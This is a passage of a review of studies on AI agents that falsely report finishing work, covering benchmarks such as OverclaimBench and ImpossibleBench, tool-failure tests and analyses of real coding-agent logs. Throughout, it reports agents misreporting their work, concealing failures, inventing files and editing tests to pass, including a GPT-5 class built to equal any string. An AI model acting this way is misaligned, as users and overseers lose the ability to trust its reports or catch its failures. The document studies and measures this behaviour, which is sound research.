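The patterns transferred well to new models but poorly to new domains. When the researcher left one model out of the training data and tested on it, the average AUROC was about 0.9. Programs trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, little better than the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest program reached 0.79 to 0.83. Those labels come from checking real outcomes, so a company would still need an outside check on some of its conversations. Other researchers have built a detector from real coding sessions instead of simulated ones.

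The study also compares how well the two methods choose runs for a person to review. It reports that the most suspicious 10% of runs include 72% of the false successes when the word-based program ranks them, and 13% when the best judge does. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging one run in ten. The AUROC comparison is more reliable because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are. Half of the runs the program flagged at the 10% level were false alarms, so it is also far from a full check.

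### Two agents on the same desktop tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared the completion claims of two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The stronger agent, a system built on Qwen3.7-Plus, claimed completion 331 times. Of these claims, 64 were false, so its claim precision, the share of claims that were true, was 80.7%. The weaker agent, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, made 214 claims, of which 118 were false, for a precision of 44.9%.

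The stronger agent never declared that it had failed, while the weaker one did so 142 times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work but removed its willingness to report trouble. Comparing two agents that differ in size, training and tools is weak evidence for that. Most of the 142 declarations may also come from runs that the 100-step limit stopped, rather than from the agent admitting failure in the ordinary sense. The weaker agent reached that limit in 147 runs, exactly the number in which it didn't claim completion. The stronger agent's count of zero excludes a separate stage of its system, which correctly refused 20 impossible tasks before the work began.

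The stronger agent solved 80.3% of the tasks, so its precision of 80.7% is almost what it would have got by saying "done" every time. The weaker agent solved 31.3%, and its precision was 44.9%. More than half of its claims were false, but whether it claimed completion was more informative about the result than it was for the stronger agent.

### Websites that confirm things that didn't happen

The airline agent could have looked up the refund and found nothing, but sometimes the system itself falsely confirms that an action worked. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this and other website faults in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They hosted seven websites themselves and ran 519 tasks twice, first on the normal site and then on a version altered with faults such as slow pages, misleading search results, temporary errors and false confirmations.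 They designed each fault so that a competent user could notice it and still complete the task.

In one task, the agent had to return an item to a shop. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, and the altered site displayed a success message without saving the return. The agent ended the run at its fifth step without checking the order's status, which would have shown that there was no return. It completed the same task on the normal site. Across the six agents that read web pages as text, 70% of runs with this kind of false confirmation failed.

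Four of these agents marked almost every run on the altered sites as finished. The task had failed in 54% of those runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, 65% for GPT-5.4 and 85% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked only about 65% of their runs as finished, and 55% and 58% of those, respectively, had failed.

Opus 4.7 was selective about marking runs as finished, which made the mark more informative. It completed 32% of the tasks on altered sites, but 45% of the runs it marked as finished were successful. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 44.5% of the tasks, and 46% of the runs it marked as finished were successful, so its mark added almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

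These figures don't measure how often agents are wrong on ordinary websites, because the researchers chose alterations that would cause trouble. On the unaltered sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 72% of the tasks. The finishing action also isn't always a claim of success, since an agent could use it to give up, but it does seem to be one in most cases. Yin and colleagues looked at failed runs that ended with the finishing action even though a required change was missing. The runs came from nine agents, including three that saw only screenshots. In 77% of these runs, the agent's last written reasoning contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "done".

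People coped with the alterations better than the agents did. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% on the normal sites to 66.4% on the altered ones. The six agents' rates fell by 18 to 28 percentage points over all 519 tasks. These rates don't show how often people wrongly thought they had finished.

### Reaching the goal without stopping

The opposite mistake is to keep working after reaching the goal. This produces no false claim, but it wastes time, and the airline agent could undo its work or issue a second refund.

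Chen and colleagues could detect this error in their simulated house because each agent had to end with a report. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of its 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of these it ran out of steps without reporting anything. It mostly kept moving around after reaching the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 577 times and failed to report it only 4 times. When agents did report correctly, they did so on average only one or two steps after reaching the goal.

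Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, instead reported success falsely in 650 episodes. In 88% of these, it had made no measurable progress, such as moving closer to the object or changing the object's state. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the model misjudged the situation or reported success to end the episode.

If every episode had ended with a report of "success", with all the earlier actions unchanged, InternVL3.5-38B's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, because many of its unreported successes would have counted. Claude Sonnet 4's score would have fallen from 21.1% to 16.0%, partly because some tasks require the agent to report whether an object is on or off, or open or closed.

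In another experiment, the researchers told the agents after each action whether something had blocked their path or an object was too far away. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached the goal and reported it correctly 13 percentage points more often. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 points, but correct ones rose by less than 1 point, and more episodes ended without a report. InternVL3.5-38B barely changed. Knowing whether each action had worked was not enough for these last two models to recognise when the whole task was done.

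### Comparing the figures

The main rates from these studies don't all use the same denominator. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* divides by failed runs, while Yin and colleagues divide by runs the agent marked as finished. The table gives both rates where the published counts allow an estimate.

| | Failed runs that ended with a completion claim | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
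| Airline, eight models | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail, eight models | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom, eight models | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% | about 71% |
| Desktop, Qwen3.7-Plus system | 90% | 19% |
| Desktop, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48% | 55% |
| Altered websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro | nearly all | 54% |
| Altered websites, Claude Opus 4.7 | about half | 55% |

The second-column figures for the first three rows are calculated as if every successful run ended with a claim and no ambiguous message contained one. The AppWorld row excludes runs without a status, and in the last two rows the finishing action counts as a claim.

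Of the two desktop agents, the Qwen3.7-Plus system looks worse in the first column because it claimed success in 90% of its failed runs, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B looks worse in the second because over half of its claims of success were false. A user who has just read "done" needs the second column, which gives the chance that the claim is false. The first column is more useful to a developer who wants to know what share of failures would go unnoticed if nobody checked the agent's claims.

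The second column also depends on how often the agents succeed, as in the earlier example with 100 tasks. The customer-service agents passed 82% of their runs, so most of their claims were true even though they often claimed success when they failed.

### What a fixed end state can miss

All of these studies compare the agent's work with a result that the researchers specified in advance. Suppose the airline agent sends $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's policy allowed only a voucher. The run fails because the database doesn't match the expected state. The phrase search then labels the run a false success because the agent's closing message says it processed a refund, even though that statement is true. The person who reviewed 200 of the labels may have caught some cases like this, but the automatic labels can't distinguish them from cases where the refund never happened.

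Yin and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking separately for required changes and forbidden ones. In 18% of the failures they classified for the six text-reading agents, the agent had made every required change but had also changed something it should have left alone. They don't count these failures as false beliefs about completion. Their scoring still gives no credit for partial work, so an agent that marks only four of the five required invoice emails as read fails the task, just like an agent that marks none.

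The answer format can also hide what a model knows. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on the tasks where Chen and colleagues' agents had to report the state of an object, because it answered only "success" or "fail". The score shows that the model didn't follow the reporting rules, but not whether it could see, for example, that a lamp was on.

An agent can also reach the correct end state despite breaking a procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes a study by Cao and colleagues of an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. In 27–78% of the runs that passed, the agent had broken a procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. An agent could issue the right refund and falsely say it had checked the policy first. The database would still be correct, so finding the false statement requires comparing the agent's report with its transcript, as the benchmark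 OverclaimBench does.

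## Benchmarks that compare reports with the work done, and tests with impossible tasks

Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 100 files of a billing service for security problems. The agent opens 60 of them, finds the one serious flaw and writes that it has reviewed every file. The finding is correct, so the agent would pass a check of the result. But the report is false, and the user believes that the other 40 files are safe.

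The agent's transcript is enough to show this. It records every file the agent opened and every line its tools returned, so anyone can compare it with the report. They don't need to guess whether the agent meant to mislead, or to know all the flaws in the code, which usually nobody does. However, the transcript can't show how carefully the agent read what it opened.

### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to build OverclaimBench, which has five review tasks. Three involve code: the agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews an infrastructure configuration, and decides whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, it checks a collection of mathematical proofs and turns a software team's backlog into a plan. Each task's collection contains between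 100 and 519 files and fits into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models in the study.

Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews and contributed only 40 runs, for a total of 1,140. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompt instructed the agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to claim success.

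A program then searched each transcript for lines that appear in only one file. It counted a file as touched if at least one such line had reached the agent, whether the agent opened the file, ran a search or had a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) read it. This rule is lenient because one line of a long file is enough.

If the agent left any file untouched, an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message, its written review and the list of untouched files. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted that the review was incomplete, had not mentioned it, or had falsely claimed a complete review.

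Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and didn't mention the untouched files in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). The table shows the number of incomplete runs of each kind, out of 100 runs per model (40 for Gemini).

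| | Incomplete runs | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | Complete review falsely claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
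| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The order of the models depends on whether silence counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but it didn't mention the missing work in 54 of the 82. Since the prompt had asked about scope, silence left out something the user wanted to know, though this is less serious than a false statement. The 52.8% figure counts only false statements.

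The counts also put an upper limit on claim precision. The agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and touched every file in only 366 runs. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, fewer than half of their claims would have been true.

### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects, such as a payments function that checks permission only for the first account in a batch, in each collection. They recorded in advance which lines an agent would have to read to identify each defect.

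Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file.

The difference probably comes mostly from how much the agents read. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the errors were harder to spot. So a review that falsely claims to be complete isn't necessarily worse than other incomplete reviews, but the claim does harm because it gives the user no reason to look again.

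Some agents missed a defect in text they had read. In a separate test with a single faulty proof, the agents that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. Naik and colleagues found that models judging proofs do the same. The agents that approved the faulty proof also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. OverclaimBench's file count can't detect a false statement like this, because the agents did open the file.

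### Requiring agents to delegate

In the main experiment, agents chose whether to use subagents. Smyth and colleagues then ran three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't make agents more honest.

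The conclusion is right for reviews that remain incomplete, but users received fewer misleading reports overall when the model used subagents. The published rates imply about 183 misleading reports in the 600 runs with subagents and about 276 in the 600 runs without them. The two groups of incomplete reviews may also differ, because delegation completed some reviews and left others unfinished. For Claude Opus 5, only six incomplete reviews remained, which is too few for a reliable rate.

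A main agent may also have less evidence about work it delegates. If a subagent skips ten of 50 files but reports reading them all, the main agent may repeat the claim without having seen the subagent's tool calls. The user still receives a false report, but the main agent has failed to check a claim rather than misreported its own actions.

### How far the rates apply

The 67.9% and 80.4% rates come from demanding reviews of large collections. Smyth and colleagues chose such collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates on everyday tasks may be much lower. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have made the benchmark harder for Claude models than for others. Gemini's result is hard to compare with the rest because it is based on only two of the five tasks, and rates varied a lot between tasks.

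Sorting the reports depends on a model's judgement, though counting the untouched files doesn't. Another judge might sort some reports differently, since "I reviewed the repository" could be a claim about every file or a loose summary. This judge received the list of untouched files, so it had an easier job than the LLM judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which had to work out whether the agent had succeeded and were misled by confident closing messages.

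### Broken tools and missing files

Agents could have finished the reviews in OverclaimBench, but other researchers have set tasks that an agent can't complete, where the agent should report failure.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 such tasks. In some, the tool for reading the attached file was broken. In others, the file didn't contain the answer, or the agent had to download a document without a download tool. GPT-5 judged the answers. To count as honest, an agent only had to mention the failure or disclose where its answer came from. It could even invent a file, as long as it indicated somewhere that the contents were made up.

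| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | The failure to read the file | 62.5% |
| File lacks the answer | The missing information | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | That it used the other file | 53.6% |
| No download tool | The failed download | 72.0% |
| Document doesn't exist | The failed download | 60.7% |

In the last two kinds of task, agents also saved an invented document under the requested name, with nothing to show it was invented, in 22% and 45% of cases. GPT-5 never concealed the failure when the document didn't exist, but concealed it in 72.5% of the tasks where only the download tool was missing.

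The answer format accounts for only part of these rates. Many of the file-reading tasks required the agent to pick one of several options or reply only with a piece of code, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of failures that were concealed fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

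### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing their tests. If the instructions ask for a function that returns 2 for a certain input, the altered test might expect 3. In another version, the test suite expects both 2 and 3 for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain the flaw if they found a flawed test. An agent that does this will fail the tests, so any run that passes has broken the instructions.

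In 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. In one task, a value had to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class that counted as equal to any string.

These rates measure cheating rather than false reports. The benchmark would still count a run as cheating if the agent openly said that it had written code only to pass the tests. But a user who looks only at the test results would mistake every such run for a success. LLM monitors that read the transcripts caught only 42–65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks.

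### Impossible questions

*BSBench* (Erziev, 2025) tests models on single questions rather than as agents. One of the 40 questions asks for a program that draws a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, which can't exist because the two short sides together are shorter than the third. A model passes only if an LLM judge decides that it clearly said the request is impossible. All the models failed on a large share of the questions. The set is small and one person wrote it, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

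Erziev also altered the science questions in GPQA by replacing the right option with "There is no correct answer". A model can establish that this option is right only if it could have solved the original question, so its score should be compared with its original score. Scores fell by around 50% on average. In a version that replaced the right option with a meaningless phrase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote that the question might contain an error and then chose one of the wrong options. Someone who saw only the chosen letter would not know that the model had noticed a problem.

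### Whether permission to report failure helps

GPQA scores fell by half even when a correct option was listed, so letting models say that a question has no answer is not always enough. Doing so made a larger difference in the agent studies.

Guo and colleagues added an instruction not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual. On the file-reading tasks, concealment fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5.

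Zhong and colleagues found that the effect of prompt wording depended on the task. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents end the run worked better there. When agents could submit a message asking for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Without this option, an agent that submitted an honest solution was told that it had failed the tests, and it had to keep working. The original rates therefore partly reflect the lack of a good way to stop, and the option may have reduced cheating by removing that pressure as well as by allowing agents to report a problem.

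Requiring the model to state whether its tool had worked also greatly reduced dishonest responses. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply, but the tool never returned a usable value. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a lack of permission. Of 688 responses, 14.1% were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.9% when the researchers added one sentence telling the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED".

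This may explain why agents in OverclaimBench so rarely admitted gaps, although they were free to do so. An agent asked only to describe the scope of its review can easily give a vague summary. An agent required to list the files it hadn't read would probably have to admit the gap or make a specific false statement, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test such a requirement.

### The developers' own measurements

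Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models for false reports before release and publish results in documents called system cards. The companies choose the tests, run most of them and decide what to publish.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Opus 5 scored better than the company's earlier models on a variety of alignment measures. Opus 5 also had the lowest rate of misleading reports among the 12 models on OverclaimBench, but its reports were still misleading for 59% of the reviews it left incomplete.

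OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate how often GPT-5.6 would misbehave in real use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the coding part used real tasks from OpenAI employees rather than prompts written to be tricky. The highest rate the article mentions for any kind of misbehaviour is about 0.25% of tasks. Smyth and colleagues note that GPT-5.6's card lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours in coding traffic, so the rate of overclaiming was presumably no higher than that. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

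On OverclaimBench, by contrast, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 205 of 300 runs, or 68%. Both figures are shares of all tasks, so the denominators don't explain the gap. The tasks probably explain much of it, since employees' requests include many short jobs that the model finishes, while OverclaimBench consists of long reviews. OpenAI may also define overclaiming more narrowly, for example by counting false statements but not omissions, or miss cases that a line-by-line comparison with the transcript would find. The 0.25% is more relevant to everyday coding at a company like OpenAI, and the 68% is more relevant to thorough reviews of large collections.

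### Misjudgement or a learned habit

An agent might falsely report a complete review because it has lost track of what it read. Or it might report success whether or not it has done the work, because it learned in training that such reports earn higher rewards. Better information about what it has read would help in the first case but might not in the second.

Some of the evidence points to misjudgement. In Sethi and colleagues' study, Gemini was never dishonest when the tool returned an error status under the standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of the responses were dishonest. The model missed many failures that it had to recognise for itself. The agents that corrected a faulty proof while describing it may also have believed the proof was sound. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 defended a wrong solution as necessary for compatibility with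 older code, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

But misjudgement can't explain all of the false reports. The tools in Guo and colleagues' study returned error messages, and the agents still concealed the failures. In one task, the agent's log shows that it found no dose for a drug, yet it reported a specific number. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 must have recognised many of the contradictions, because it flagged them once it had the option. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If they were only misjudging how much they had read, the claims should be much rarer when most of the work is missing.

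Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce such a habit. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries of unfinished work, the incentive described earlier. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported. The graders would then have made no mistakes, but the models could have learned to report completion without learning that the report depends on the work.

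In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model more responsive to what it believes graders reward. They used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

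The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, in which the model could falsify records, showed the same pattern. Before it saw any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise nearly as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards completion. So breaking the promise was close to its normal behaviour, and the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed that behaviour.

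A general rise in obedience to authority is an unlikely explanation. In tests of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership, while their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. However, the size of the increase varied between tasks, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main coding tests.

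This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. It is less direct evidence about OverclaimBench, because breaking a promise differs from misreporting a review, and the released o3 had further training. OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. GPT-5's rates of 0% with nonexistent documents and 72.5% with a missing download tool suggest that such training may not carry over even to closely related cases. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

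Each explanation probably accounts for some of the false reports, but OverclaimBench can't show how many. Researchers could find out by asking the agent, just before it writes its report, to list the files it has opened. An accurate list followed by a claim of complete review would suggest habit, while a list that includes unopened files would suggest misjudgement. Sethi and colleagues' status line is a small version of this test. It removed nearly all of the dishonest answers, so Gemini could evidently recognise most of the failures it had left out, although asking for a status may itself have prompted the model to check.

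## Evidence from records of real use

Benchmark rates can't show how often users receive false reports, because researchers choose the tasks, sometimes because they provoke such reports. Records of real sessions contain tasks that people wanted done, described in their own words. They also show what happened next, including whether the agent, a tool or the user discovered a failure. But nobody wrote down the correct result in advance, so researchers have to work out whether the agent's report was true from the commands, the output and the user's replies.

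### A database repair that didn't work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged the claim, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every block of SQL (database commands) because each block began with a comment.

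The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit did not have the effect it claimed. The agent could evidently find the fault, since it did so once the user objected. It had claimed success without checking, and the user verified the result by restarting.

The session comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share their work with coding agents. Yang and colleagues checked a random sample of reports from SWE-chat to estimate how often agents make such claims. They also collected claims from the logs that users had challenged, to study their types and what happens afterwards.

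### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool output that preceded it, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that the records didn't establish, so a claim was not unfaithful merely because it hadn't been tested.

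Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37.24% figure has a margin of sampling error of about 4.5 points in either direction. The rate per claim is lower, at 21% (about 484 of 2,356 claims), as inferred from figures in a later part of the study.

The 37% is the share of reports found unfaithful, not the share of tasks that failed. An agent can fix a bug and still describe the cause wrongly, and under this definition even a miscount makes a report unfaithful. This broad definition is one reason the figure is so far above OpenAI's estimates of misbehaviour in its employees' coding tasks. The true share may be higher, though, because reports with claims that the records couldn't settle stayed in the total without counting as unfaithful.

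### Claims that users challenged

For the other part of the study, Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that a user disputed and that the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

An admission like this is weak evidence on its own, since models sometimes abandon right answers when challenged. Suppose users challenge 80 false claims and 20 true ones, and an agent concedes 95% of the false claims but also 40% of the true ones. Of its 84 concessions, 8 will be mistaken. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each disputed claim against the records, and could establish what was wrong with 339 of them. They left the other 56 out of their classification because the records didn't settle the matter and the agent's concession would have been the main evidence.

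The table shows what the 339 claims got wrong. Some claims belong to more than one group, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What was wrong | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
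| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong place or version | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy", but the health check covered the old version |

Many of these reports accompanied real work. Before the agent wrote "Done", it had merged the changes, and the code had passed 225 tests. The tests were an external check of the code, but not of whether the changes had reached the user's pull request, the page where developers review proposed changes. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts.

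In 56 of the overstated claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. In one case, a rebuilt plugin started in 19 milliseconds when tested with a stand-in for the real program. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. In another 110 claims, the agent overlooked a required part of the work, and in 71 it promised behaviour that the program didn't deliver under some condition.

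Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those counted here. A user who restarts a server will discover that the repair failed, but a wrong explanation of a bug may never cause a visible error. Multiplying 37% by 69.3% therefore does not show that 26% of all reports overstate success, because the 37% comes from reports drawn at random and the 69.3% from claims that a user noticed, an agent admitted and the records confirmed.

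### The cost of a false report

Yang and colleagues traced 286 of the challenged cases. Dealing with the problem took a further 4.3 user turns and 12.71 minutes on average. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. In the slowest tenth of cases, it took more than half an hour.

The minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running tools. They exclude the gaps before the user's next message, when the user might be restarting the server, reading code or working out what to write. They also exclude any work the user based on the false report before discovering the problem. The user could therefore lose much more than 12.71 minutes.

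However, the measured time includes repairing or finishing the work, and some of that would have been necessary even after an honest report. In the database case, someone would still have had to fix the routine. To measure the time added by the false claim itself, researchers would have to compare these cases with similar failures that the agent reported honestly.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% of a random sample of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31% after excluding the first challenge in each case. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software, regardless of what the agent had claimed about it.

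### What users notice

Yang and colleagues found the challenged claims through an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the two studies aren't independent. Tang, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions from the public sources SWE-chat and SpecStory for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

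Agents reported inaccurately on their own work in 22.58% of the episodes with a visible objection. Violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. The 22.58% amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of all sessions contained an objection to an inaccurate report.

Comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much users miss. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these episodes, apparently all those in SWE-chat, which has 5,785 sessions. Users therefore visibly objected to an inaccurate report in at most 21% of sessions. Yet 37% of the randomly chosen reports contained an unfaithful claim, even though the researchers checked only one report per session. Part of the gap comes from Yang and colleagues' broader definition and from episodes that GPT-5.4 missed,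 and some users may have fixed an error without telling the agent. Still, many unfaithful claims probably went unnoticed.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of the episodes. In 91.49% of these, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. They argue from this that the safety of coding agents depends on developers' oversight. The figures are only limited evidence for this, because an episode entered the study only if the developer objected or made a correction. Cases where an agent noticed and corrected its own false claim first would usually be missing.

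Agents corrected themselves more often when they had issued a faulty command, doing so in about 20% of the resolved episodes. Tang and colleagues attribute this to error messages, which expose such mistakes immediately. An agent that wrongly treats a task as finished may get no such message.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of the episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so the growing share doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 messages while the share involving inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, the number of inaccurate reports would fall from 20 to 15. The increase in share also wasn't statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents in the terminal.

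Both studies use logs that developers chose to make public, and these developers are probably early adopters. About 95% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat came from Claude models, all used before May 2026. The 37% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents from other AI companies, or about corporate projects with formal reviews.

### Complaints about delegation

People also describe agent failures online. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of such failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of these descriptions (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, usually by claiming to have done something it hadn't. One user asked an agent to change 15 files and later discovered that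 it had not updated one of them, although it had reported doing so.

The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress. Complaints about agents that stopped before the task was done were less common, at 4.5%.

These percentages don't show how common each failure is. People post when something annoys or surprises them, and they can't complain about a false report they never discovered. The researchers also excluded plain failures of ability, such as not solving a coding problem. The complaints are mainly about coding because the researchers found only small and mostly inactive communities for other uses of agents, such as writing and office work.

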